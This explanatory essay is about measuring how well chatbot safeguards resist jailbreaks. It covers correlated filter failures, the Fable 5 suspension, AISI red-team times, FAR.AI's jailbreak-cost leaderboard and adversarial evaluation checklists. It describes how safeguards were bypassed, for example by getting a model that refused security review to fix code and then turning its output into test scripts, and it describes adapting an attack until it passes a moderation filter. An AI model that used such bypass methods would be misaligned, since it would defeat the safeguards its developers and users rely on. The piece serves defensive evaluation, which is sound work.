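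Suppose that one attack in ten is unusually clever and gets past each of two filters 91% of the time, while ordinary attacks do so 1% of the time. Each filter then misses 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10%, of all attacks. Multiplying these two rates would give 1% for attacks that get past both filters, but the true figure is 0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01², or 8.3%. It is higher because the same attacks tend to get past both filters, even though neither filter affects the other.

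For any two filters that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation matters most for good filters. If each misses 1% and the correlation is 0.5, about 0.5% of attacks get past both, which is 50 times what multiplication predicts.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, published in August 2026, tested real safeguards. Its full stack on Vicuna included a guardrail model that blocked nearly everything, so the researchers also attacked the other six safeguards without it. The first row of the table shows the product of the success rates they reported for each safeguard alone.

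| Calculation or test | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate rates | 14% |
| Count the requests that beat all six safeguards in separate attacks | 47% |
| Attack the six-layer stack itself | 57% |
| Attack the best single layer | 65% |
| Attack the model with no safeguard | 74% |

Multiplying the attack's success rates against each layer gives a badly wrong estimate here, partly because the attack succeeded only 74% of the time even without a safeguard. Five of the six layers made no clear difference to that rate, but each one still makes the product smaller. A vendor could therefore get an impressive figure by stacking filters that do nothing.

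The second row avoids that mistake but is still too optimistic. Safeguards can interfere with one another when combined, and an attacker who targets the whole stack may find prompts that separate tests miss. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

Most of the shared failures seem to come from the requests themselves. Excluding the guardrail model, 71% of the correlation between safeguards disappeared after controlling for how easily each request succeeded on the unprotected model. Both models in the study are small and old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products. But a vendor that claims a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for a stack of safeguards should have attacked the assembled stack about 30,000 times.

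### Attackers don't draw at random

These calculations apply only to the kind of attacks that the testers sampled. Suppose one in a billion of the messages a tester might draw makes the chatbot reveal a balance. A test with 30,000 random messages will almost certainly miss any such message, and the bound of 1 in 10,000 will be correct. But an attacker who finds one can send it every time, so the safeguard's failure rate against this attacker is 100%.

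The guardrail model in the layered-safeguards study is a less extreme example. It let through 3% of 300 attempts by a program that recombined stock sentences, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. A second attacker, a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own requests, succeeded in 19.3% of attempts, although it typically tried only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. The interval was a reasonable estimate for the first attacker, but more tests with that attacker would only have narrowed it around 3%.

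In image recognition, random sampling can give a guarantee that holds even against an adaptive attacker. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn an ordinary image classifier into a more stable one. The new classifier adds random noise to each of many copies of a picture, runs the original classifier on all of them and takes the most common label.

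Changing the picture slightly moves this cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the clouds before and after the change mostly overlap. If nearly all the copies had the same label before the change, most of them must still have it afterward. More precisely, if a share *p* of the noisy copies gets one label, and *p* is above one half, that label stays the same for every change smaller than

σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

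Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 99%, the safe distance is 2.3σ. No change within that distance will work, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and can search without limit.

The classifier can't try every possible pattern of noise, so Cohen and colleagues estimate *p* from random samples. If *n* copies all get the same label, they can say with confidence 1 − α that *p* is at least α<sup>1/*n*</sup>. This is the bank's formula, written for the share of successes instead of failures. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 matching copies guarantee a distance of about 2.5σ, and 100,000 extend it only to about 3.8σ.

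"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" tested its method on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Using 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, it guaranteed the correct label for 49% of pictures against any change of size 0.5, which is enough to alter 1,000 pixel values by about 4 on a scale of 255. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. For changes of size 3, the guarantee covered only 12% of pictures. The paper also proved that the guarantee can't be extended to larger changes without knowing more about the classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same sampling results would get the label wrong.

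The guarantee works because the size of a change to a picture is easy to define, and a small enough change doesn't alter the correct label. Text has no comparable measure, because changing one word can turn an ordinary question into an attack, and an attack can still work after being completely reworded. Researchers could prove that a filter withstands, for example, the replacement of any three words with synonyms, but an attacker could replace more than three.

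Defining a failure is harder too. *Position* (2025) argues that general-purpose language models have no single well-defined task to secure, which makes their security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate than those posed by small changes to images. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that testers have to compare whole distributions of possible answers, and that developers disagree about what their models should do. The bank has less trouble because it knows what a leaked balance looks like. But it still can't list or measure every way a customer might ask for one, unless it replaces free text with a menu of fixed questions and tests every option.

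## What one successful attack shows

Suppose a tester sends the bank's chatbot an unusual message and the chatbot reveals another customer's balance. This disproves the vendor's claim that no wording can extract a balance, though no number of refusals could have proved it. But the bank still doesn't know whether the flaw is minor or disastrous. A successful attack can be as hard to interpret as a refusal, partly for the same reasons.

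### Four questions about a break

The bank needs to know how many accounts the method works on and how reliably, what resources an attacker needs, and how much harm the answer does.

A screenshot of a stranger's balance could come from either of two attacks on a bank with 100,000 customers. One works every time, but only on the 100 accounts whose records contain a rare formatting error, and the bank could probably protect those customers in an afternoon by correcting their records. The other works only once in 200 attempts, but it works on any account, so it exposes every customer. If each attempt costs one cent, a fraud ring would pay about $2 per balance, unless account monitoring cut it off first.

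A screenshot of one successful attack is weak evidence that the attack works reliably, because attackers usually publish their successes and not their failures. If someone tried an attack once and it worked, its success rate is probably at least 5%, since a lower rate would produce that result less than one time in 20. If they tried 1,000 times and published the only success, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only about 1 in 20,000. The bank can learn much more by repeating the attack. Ten successes in ten new attempts would support a rate of at least 74%.

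The harm from a successful attack depends on what attackers gain that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. If someone tricks the chatbot into reciting the bank's published interest rates, nobody loses anything, even if the system prompt forbids it. Account balances aren't available elsewhere, so almost any method that reveals one is harmful. It is harder to judge what attackers gain from a general-purpose model, because a forbidden answer may also be in a textbook or available from a weaker model. In June 2026, a dispute over this question took one of the most capable public models offline for almost three weeks.

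### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The company says it couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

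The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. With this method, they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the finding as a narrow potential jailbreak that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company said the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this one, no leading developer could release a new model.

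After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

The government published less about its reasons. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

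The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. If safeguards are all that keep the public from using those abilities, a hole in the safeguards is alarming until someone finds out how large it is. Officials were worried about more than one company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

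Some critics of the order denied that the Amazon researchers had bypassed anything. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who explains that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand, in several steps. Moussouris argues that finding, fixing and testing flaws is everyday defensive work, and that a model that couldn't help with it would be worse at fixing software.

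Other commentators replied that Fable 5 was supposed to block many harmless-looking cybersecurity requests, because attackers can use the answers too. In their view, any method that obtains such an answer shows the safeguard has failed. Some also doubted the comparison with weaker models. A weak model may recognize a flaw when given the right piece of code, but may be unable to search a large program by itself.

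The first of these objections is right about the safeguard but doesn't establish much about the danger. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it reported that the Amazon method got past the classifiers within that margin. The safeguard therefore failed to block something it was meant to block, even if attackers gained nothing from it.

The doubt about weaker models is harder to dismiss. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Since weaker models could find these flaws too, the demonstration neither shows nor rules out that the method unlocks the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. A better test would apply the method to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a mild verdict, although it reports that researchers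 at the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. This shows that the company fixed the known problem, but not how well the classifier handles other methods. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. If Anthropic is right that the method did no harm, blocking it probably did little to hinder attackers.

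The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

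### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and CNAS both responded to the dispute by proposing criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The table compares them.

| | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | Whether it works for one prompt, one field or several |
| Added harm | How far it takes attackers beyond existing tools | How dangerous the answers are, and whether they are available elsewhere |
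| Effort | How much skill and work it takes to turn it into an attack | No separate criterion |
| Spread | How easily attackers can obtain it | How many people can obtain or reproduce it |
| Length of task | No separate criterion | Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or long autonomous work |

Neither proposal has a separate criterion for reliability, though Anthropic's first outline gave methods that need many retries a lower score for effort. Its later draft also lowers the score for added harm if an attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the useful answers.

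Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a grade from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that provides nothing beyond what existing tools offer gets a 0, however broad it is. The company's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get a 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

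By this rule, the Amazon finding would also get a 0 if weaker models could do everything it involved, so its grade would depend entirely on the comparison that critics disputed. If several companies offered equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, the rule would also let each company argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds little, because attackers can get the same help from a competitor.

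### Hours of expert work

Testers often report how long it took them to break a safeguard. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes, while breaking those of another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

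That is about a 40-fold increase, but it compares only one break of each model. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work, a single success after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average time of about 2 to 280 hours. Under the same assumption, two equally strong safeguards would produce a gap this large only about 5% of the time, so the second was probably stronger, but the true gap could be tiny or more than a thousandfold. Real times probably vary less than this assumption implies, because experts learn as they work.

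Davies (2025), who leads the AISI red team behind these figures, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. The team had to develop a new attack for the second model, so part of the 40-fold gap is the difference between using an attack and inventing one. Having to invent an attack is still a real obstacle, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours.

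The time also depends on what the attacker asks for. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. A developer that reports only the time for its best-protected subject can make the whole product look harder to break than it is. Times also vary among recent models from different companies, with some taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

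In 2026, AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) likewise describes the team getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 states that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

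Anthropic nevertheless maintained on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if AISI's method worked on too narrow a range of requests to count as universal. But readers who saw only one of them would get very different impressions of the model depending on which it was.

The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six hours for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving, because the first test concerned biology and the second hacking, and the testers had also improved. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such software can do more in an hour than one without it, so a new safeguard that takes six hours to break may be stronger than an older one that took seven. A count of expert hours also leaves out the cost of running the software.

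### The price of a universal jailbreak

Measuring cost in dollars avoids some of these problems if testers use the same software on every model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four commercial models this way for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

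The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on another 24. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 in that field. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one field.

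| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

This is strong evidence that, when the tests took place in July 2026, the first two models were easier to break than the last two. By then, Fable 5 had the new classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report. Developers have since released new models, which may rank differently.

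The expert's results also show how much a cost estimate depends on skill. Only 6.3% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. The expert hadn't tuned the combinations to either model, and tuning them might have produced even more universal jailbreaks.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show that every combination fails. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work could still be as high as 0.3%. Out of 100 million combinations, that is 300,000, though many of them would be minor variations of one another. The $14,200 figure comes from the same kind of calculation. It estimates the least an attacker should expect to spend searching at random with FAR.AI's software, but a lucky or skilled attacker could spend much less.

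Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. FAR.AI presents it as a minimum standard, so failing it is stronger evidence of weak safeguards than passing it is of strong ones.

The reported cost of jailbreaking a model depends heavily on how one calculates it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, and that jailbreaking Grok for cyberattacks cost only $24. These figures appear to be averages, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found.

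The technical report also estimates the cost of finding one jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably, adjusted for near-copies. The estimate is $206 for Grok on cyberattacks and at least $307 for Gemini in every field. If the attacker skips the cheap first check and fully tests every combination, the cost for Gemini rises to between $1,900 and $6,200 in the four fields where it was jailbroken. The models rank in the same order either way, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates.

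The announcement also says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every field. But the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in just one field, and none of the 1,500 combinations met that standard against Grok in biology.

That result in biology may be partly due to the automatic grader, which missed a third of the real successes in biology when checked against human labels. If it missed the same share in the main test, a method that worked on every request would score only about 67%, too low to count as a universal jailbreak. It probably missed fewer, since long, detailed answers are easier to recognize and ten combinations did meet the standard in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks but found no sign that this affected the comparison between models.

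They also didn't check whether the answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less capable, so a detailed answer to a dangerous question may contain mistakes that make it useless. Timm and colleagues cite research that found that this effect disappears as models improve. Even so, their prices are for getting a model to answer, and the help an attacker receives may be worth less.

Finding a jailbreak can cost far more than using one. If someone spends $14,200 on a search and shares the result with 1,000 people, the search costs $14.20 per person. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a public forum pays nothing for the search. The jailbreak stays cheap to use until the developer notices and blocks it. For an open-weight model, it may stay cheap permanently, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

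### How much work a filter adds

A jailbreak that works on a language model may fail against the finished product. Xin and colleagues tested ten published attacks on seven models, with one of six filters checking the prompts and, in most cases, the answers. The test set contained 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics.

Filters stopped much of what the models let through. One automated attack succeeded on 98% of requests against Mistral-7B. When the researchers added OpenAI's moderation filter, 28% of the attack's attempts passed without being flagged. The guardrail model Llama Guard let 8% pass, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 let 1% pass when it served as a filter. (These figures include attempts that got past the filter but failed to produce a harmful answer.)

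Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested, and they single out PromptGuard and o3 as effective. But PromptGuard also flagged every harmless request, so its flags can't distinguish attacks from harmless requests. o3 flagged 14% of harmless requests and took about seven seconds to check each sample. Llama Guard seems more practical, since it flagged 6% of harmless requests and was hundreds of times faster, but it let more attacks through.

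The published attacks were also designed to beat models, not these filters. In a small additional experiment, Xin and colleagues changed the automated attack so that it kept searching until an answer also got past OpenAI's moderation filter.

| Attack on Mistral-7B | Success rate | Average rounds per success |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no filter | 97.6% | Not reported |
| Original attack, with filter | 28.4% | 1.83 |
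| Adapted attack, with filter | 88.3% | 2.52 |

The filter did make attacks harder. Xin and colleagues emphasize that the adapted attack still succeeded less often than the original did without a filter, and needed more computing. But the extra work came to less than one additional round per success, which would hardly discourage a fraud ring. The experiment covered only one attack, one small model and one filter, and a stronger filter might have added much more work.

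## Evaluation rules from adversarial machine learning applied to guardrail claims

The designers of the broken image defenses tested their own work, and many made the same mistakes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned those mistakes into a checklist for evaluating defenses. They included an item only if they knew of several failed evaluations in which following it would have exposed the flaw. Most of the rules also apply to chatbot safeguards, but some rely on properties of images that text lacks.

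### Five rules and how well they carry over

Designers should begin by stating a threat model, because nobody can properly test a claim without one. A vendor that says only that its product is "robust" can dismiss any leak as the result of an unrealistic attack. A bank using the product could just as unfairly call it broken because an employee with a database password can read balances. Attackers must also stay within the threat model. If a defense claims to resist only changes up to a certain size, someone who fools it with a larger change has learned something useful but hasn't disproved the claim.

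Carlini and colleagues argue that the threat model should assume the attacker knows how the defense works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after a rule from 1883. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it through queries. A password meets both conditions. The wording of a system prompt is a poor secret because a user may be able to get the chatbot to repeat it.

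All of this applies to language models except the limit on inputs. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain that image researchers allowed only small changes because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack. A language model's forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the user typed, so the attacker may use any wording. The vendor can instead limit the attacker's resources and access, such as messages, accounts, hours and money. These limits are less precise than a maximum change per color value.

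Once they have a threat model, designers should attack the complete defense as hard as they can, starting by asking what could defeat it. Running published attacks with their default settings isn't enough, since other people tuned those attacks to earlier defenses. Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their re-test of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. They now regret not making that clear and ask others not to cite their paper to justify such tests.

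This rule applies fully to language model safeguards, as adaptive attacks on them showed, but it is harder to follow there. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst inputs. The gap now looks smaller, at least for prompt injection, because the search program that Nasr and colleagues used did about as well as a strong contestant. But the contestants together found weaknesses that the program missed, so a vendor should hire people to attack its safeguards as well as run software.

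The testers then need to check that the attack itself works. An attack that takes many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step, and an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one with less. Larger changes to a picture should succeed more often than smaller ones, and with no limit on the size of the change, the attack should always succeed. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably malfunctioning, and its low success rate isn't evidence that the defense works. These checks would have exposed the faulty test of the classifier that supposedly stayed fairly accurate even when the attacker could turn every picture gray.

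Several of these checks have direct equivalents for chatbots. The attack should work when the safeguard is off, 20 attempts should do at least as well as five, and a tailored attack should do better than a standard one. The tailored attack on Progent did no better than the standard one.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the length of the search. If the success rate rises, the original search was too short, as it probably was in the contests between Claude, GPT and Gemini. Attacks on text may keep improving for longer than is practical to test. In that case, the vendor should report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

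The gray picture has no good equivalent for chatbots, because nobody knows in advance that an unlimited attacker must succeed against a particular one. But testers can follow another of the checklist's suggestions and try a new attack on a deliberately broken system. The vendor could give them a copy of the chatbot whose output filter ignores every tenth account. If they don't notice the flaw, their failure to break the real product is only weak evidence that it is secure.

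When testers use several attacks, they should report the worst result for each input. Suppose they try three attacks on ten invented customers. One attack gets the balances of customers 1 to 3, another those of customers 4 to 6, and another those of customers 7 and 8. No attack succeeds on more than 30% of customers, but someone who tries all three gets 80% of the balances. If *s*(*a*, *x*) is 1 when attack *a* succeeds on customer *x* and 0 otherwise, the vendor should report

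average over *x* of [ max<sub>*a*</sub> *s*(*a*, *x*) ],

which is 80% here, instead of

max<sub>*a*</sub> [ average over *x* of *s*(*a*, *x*) ],

which is 30%. Carlini and colleagues note that on images the two figures are often close. That seems less likely for chatbots, where attacks can work in completely different ways. The rule otherwise applies unchanged, except that every added attack gives an unreliable grader another chance to report a false success.

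Finally, designers should release their code and trained models so others can find errors they missed. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine image defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Few people re-test defenses even when it is easy. Carlini and colleagues counted roughly ten papers proposing defenses for every paper that re-tested earlier ones.

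This rule is the hardest to apply to commercial chatbots, because their developers rarely release the models and may change them without notice. A researcher who can't reproduce a published attack then can't tell whether the original report was wrong or the developer has since changed the system. As a partial substitute, the vendor could keep a frozen copy of the tested version, let outsiders attack it under a confidentiality agreement, and give the bank the full record of results.

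The checklist also requires reporting accuracy on ordinary inputs, to catch defenses that stop attacks by making the product much worse. For a chatbot, this means reporting how often it refuses harmless requests.

### What counts as a failure, and what a checklist can't do

Automatic graders create a problem that image researchers seldom had. Rando and colleagues point out that a grader's scores can be badly misleading when the safeguard is a filter similar to the grader. The filter blocks the answers that the grader would have counted as harmful, so the safeguard gets a nearly perfect score. Harmful answers that both miss still reach the user, but they are not counted in the results.

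Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every context, whereas an image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers that are each harmless alone. Even the bank has this problem, since several replies could together reveal a balance that none of them states.

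Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could follow every rule on the list, and that some of the strongest defenses, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't follow them all. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how answering the checklist can become a formality. An appendix in a later version of the paper goes through the items one at a time. The entry for "state a precise threat model" lists things that the defense doesn't contain, such as a detector, but doesn't state any limit on what the attacker may do.

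### The UK institute's five steps

The checklist was written for research papers, but a company releasing a product also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The AI Security Institute divides this work into five steps.

The developer first turns its policies into requirements for its safeguards. For example, the policy "users may not use the model for cyberattacks" becomes the requirement "safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyberattacks", which testers can try to show is not met. The developer then lists its safeguards, including those that keep attackers out (at the bank, perhaps the login page), those that stop attackers who have access (the output filter), and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time (a procedure for fixing newly discovered holes).

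Next, the developer collects evidence, such as red teaming and static tests, and has outsiders gather some of it or review it. The developer also plans regular re-tests, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that was adequate at release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirements. The institute recommends showing this justification to relevant outsiders and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

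The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a "lightweight template" of questions to help developers follow its steps. A common format would help a buyer compare two products and notice what a vendor had left out. But a developer can complete every step and still not know whether, for example, a safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break is strong enough. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as the problem of setting thresholds on test results for a given level of risk.

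### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes one solution. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that releasing it with safeguards keeps the expected harm below a chosen threshold.

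Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need. Red team members then try to get the model to answer those requests, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after each hour of work. Each answer gets a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

Repeatedly banning the testers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes by trying to get around the identity checks. The resulting curve shows how long it takes to get any given number of answers past the safeguards.

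The developer then has to work out how many people this delay would stop. Experts estimate how many novices make a serious attempt each year, how long they persist before giving up, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without the model and with an unprotected version of it. If *Q* is the number of harmful requests that a novice makes per week with the unprotected model, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

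*p*<sub>safeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

Safeguards slow a novice down, but they don't change what the novice can achieve with a given set of answers.

Suppose novices make five requests a week, and getting 50 answers past the safeguards takes 20 extra weeks. A novice then needs 30 weeks to reach the chance of success that the unprotected model would give in 10 weeks. Suppose also that 100 people try each year, 80 of whom give up after 10 weeks and 20 after 30 weeks. The table gives the other figures in this invented example.

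| | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 30 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.38 |
| Unprotected model | 2% | 10% | 3.60 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | 0.56 |

The last column is 80 times the first chance plus 20 times the second. If each success does $10 million of damage, releasing the unprotected model adds about $32 million of expected damage a year, while releasing it with safeguards adds $1.8 million. For a continuous range of persistence times, the expected damage in each row is

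*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage per success, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. The harm that the release adds is *R* with the safeguarded model minus *R* with no model.

With a threshold of $2 million, this developer could release the model. But if 200 people try each year instead of 100, the added damage doubles to $3.6 million and the same safeguards are no longer enough. The red team can't measure how many criminals will try, so the decision may depend on a guess even when the safeguard test was excellent.

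The estimate also changes after release, because far more people start looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep testing, watch the internet and black markets for new methods, and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if risk is on course to exceed the threshold. In their simulation, which used made-up settings, a universal jailbreak defeated all the safeguards overnight. Risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to complete their attempts, so responding within a month was fast enough.

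The whole chain depends on the assumptions that the number of attempts stays the same from year to year, even after a public jailbreak, that the model helps only by saving time, and that novices ask for the same things in the same order with or without safeguards. It also depends on the red team being more skilled than the average novice, with at least the same resources, and on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues call some of these assumptions false, but they think all of them can be made to err on the side of caution.

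The safety case lists only "expert assessment" as evidence for several of these assumptions. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and argue that it is still generally better than no model. That seems right, mainly because the developer has to write down guesses that it would otherwise leave unstated. An outsider can then ask why the developer expects 100 attempts and not 200.

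The method suits harms that take weeks of work and many answers. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause harm or the harm follows quickly, and they leave quick harms as an open problem. The bank has this difficulty because one reply can disclose a balance. It needs a claim about how often that happens rather than how many weeks an attacker would lose.

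### The vendor's claim, rewritten

The vendor told the bank that its protection was robust. The table shows an invented example of a claim that the bank could check instead. A campaign here means a series of attempts to get one invented customer's balance.

| Part of the claim | What the vendor states |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Complete chatbot, version 4.1, tested November 9–20, 2026. Any change to the language model, system prompt, filter or lookup tool requires a new test. |
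| Scope | Jailbreaks by logged-in customers typing in English. The test didn't cover prompt injection. |
| What counts as a failure | Any reply that discloses another customer's balance or information about it |
| Attacker's access | Ordinary customer access, plus a full description of the safeguards |
| Attacker's budget | 20 messages per campaign, after which account monitoring locks the user out |
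| Tests | 628 campaigns by an adaptive attack program that started afresh each time. The vendor fixed this number in advance. |
| Result | 2 failures, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.0% of campaigns |
| Human attackers | Five outside testers spent 200 hours and found no method that worked on more than one account |
| Over-refusal | The chatbot blocked 31 of 2,000 harmless questions about customers' own or shared accounts (1.6%) |
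| Grader check | Software searched every reply for the invented balances, and a person read all the remaining replies |

The bank can now test the vendor's claim. It would disprove the claim if it repeated the 628 campaigns and found 20 failures, or if it hired someone who found a method that works on every account. The bank can also see what the vendor hasn't claimed, such as any protection against a document planted by a stranger.

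The budget is fair only if the lockout works, so the bank should test separately whether an attacker can get around the lockout by opening new accounts. The confidence bound applies only to this attack program, which is why the claim also includes human attackers.

Reading all the replies, of which there are at most 12,560, would take about 35 hours at ten seconds each. If the person had read a random 500 and found no missed leaks, the true rate of missed leaks could still be 0.6%, or about 75 missed leaks, far more than the two that the vendor reported.

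The rewritten claim is much less attractive than "robust", and the vendor may lose the sale because of it. The two failures already violate the bank's absolute rule. At the upper bound, a fraud ring that ran 300 such campaigns would expect to learn three account balances. The vendor should have restricted the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's account from the start, and a bank that sees these figures will probably insist on that restriction.

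### Objections

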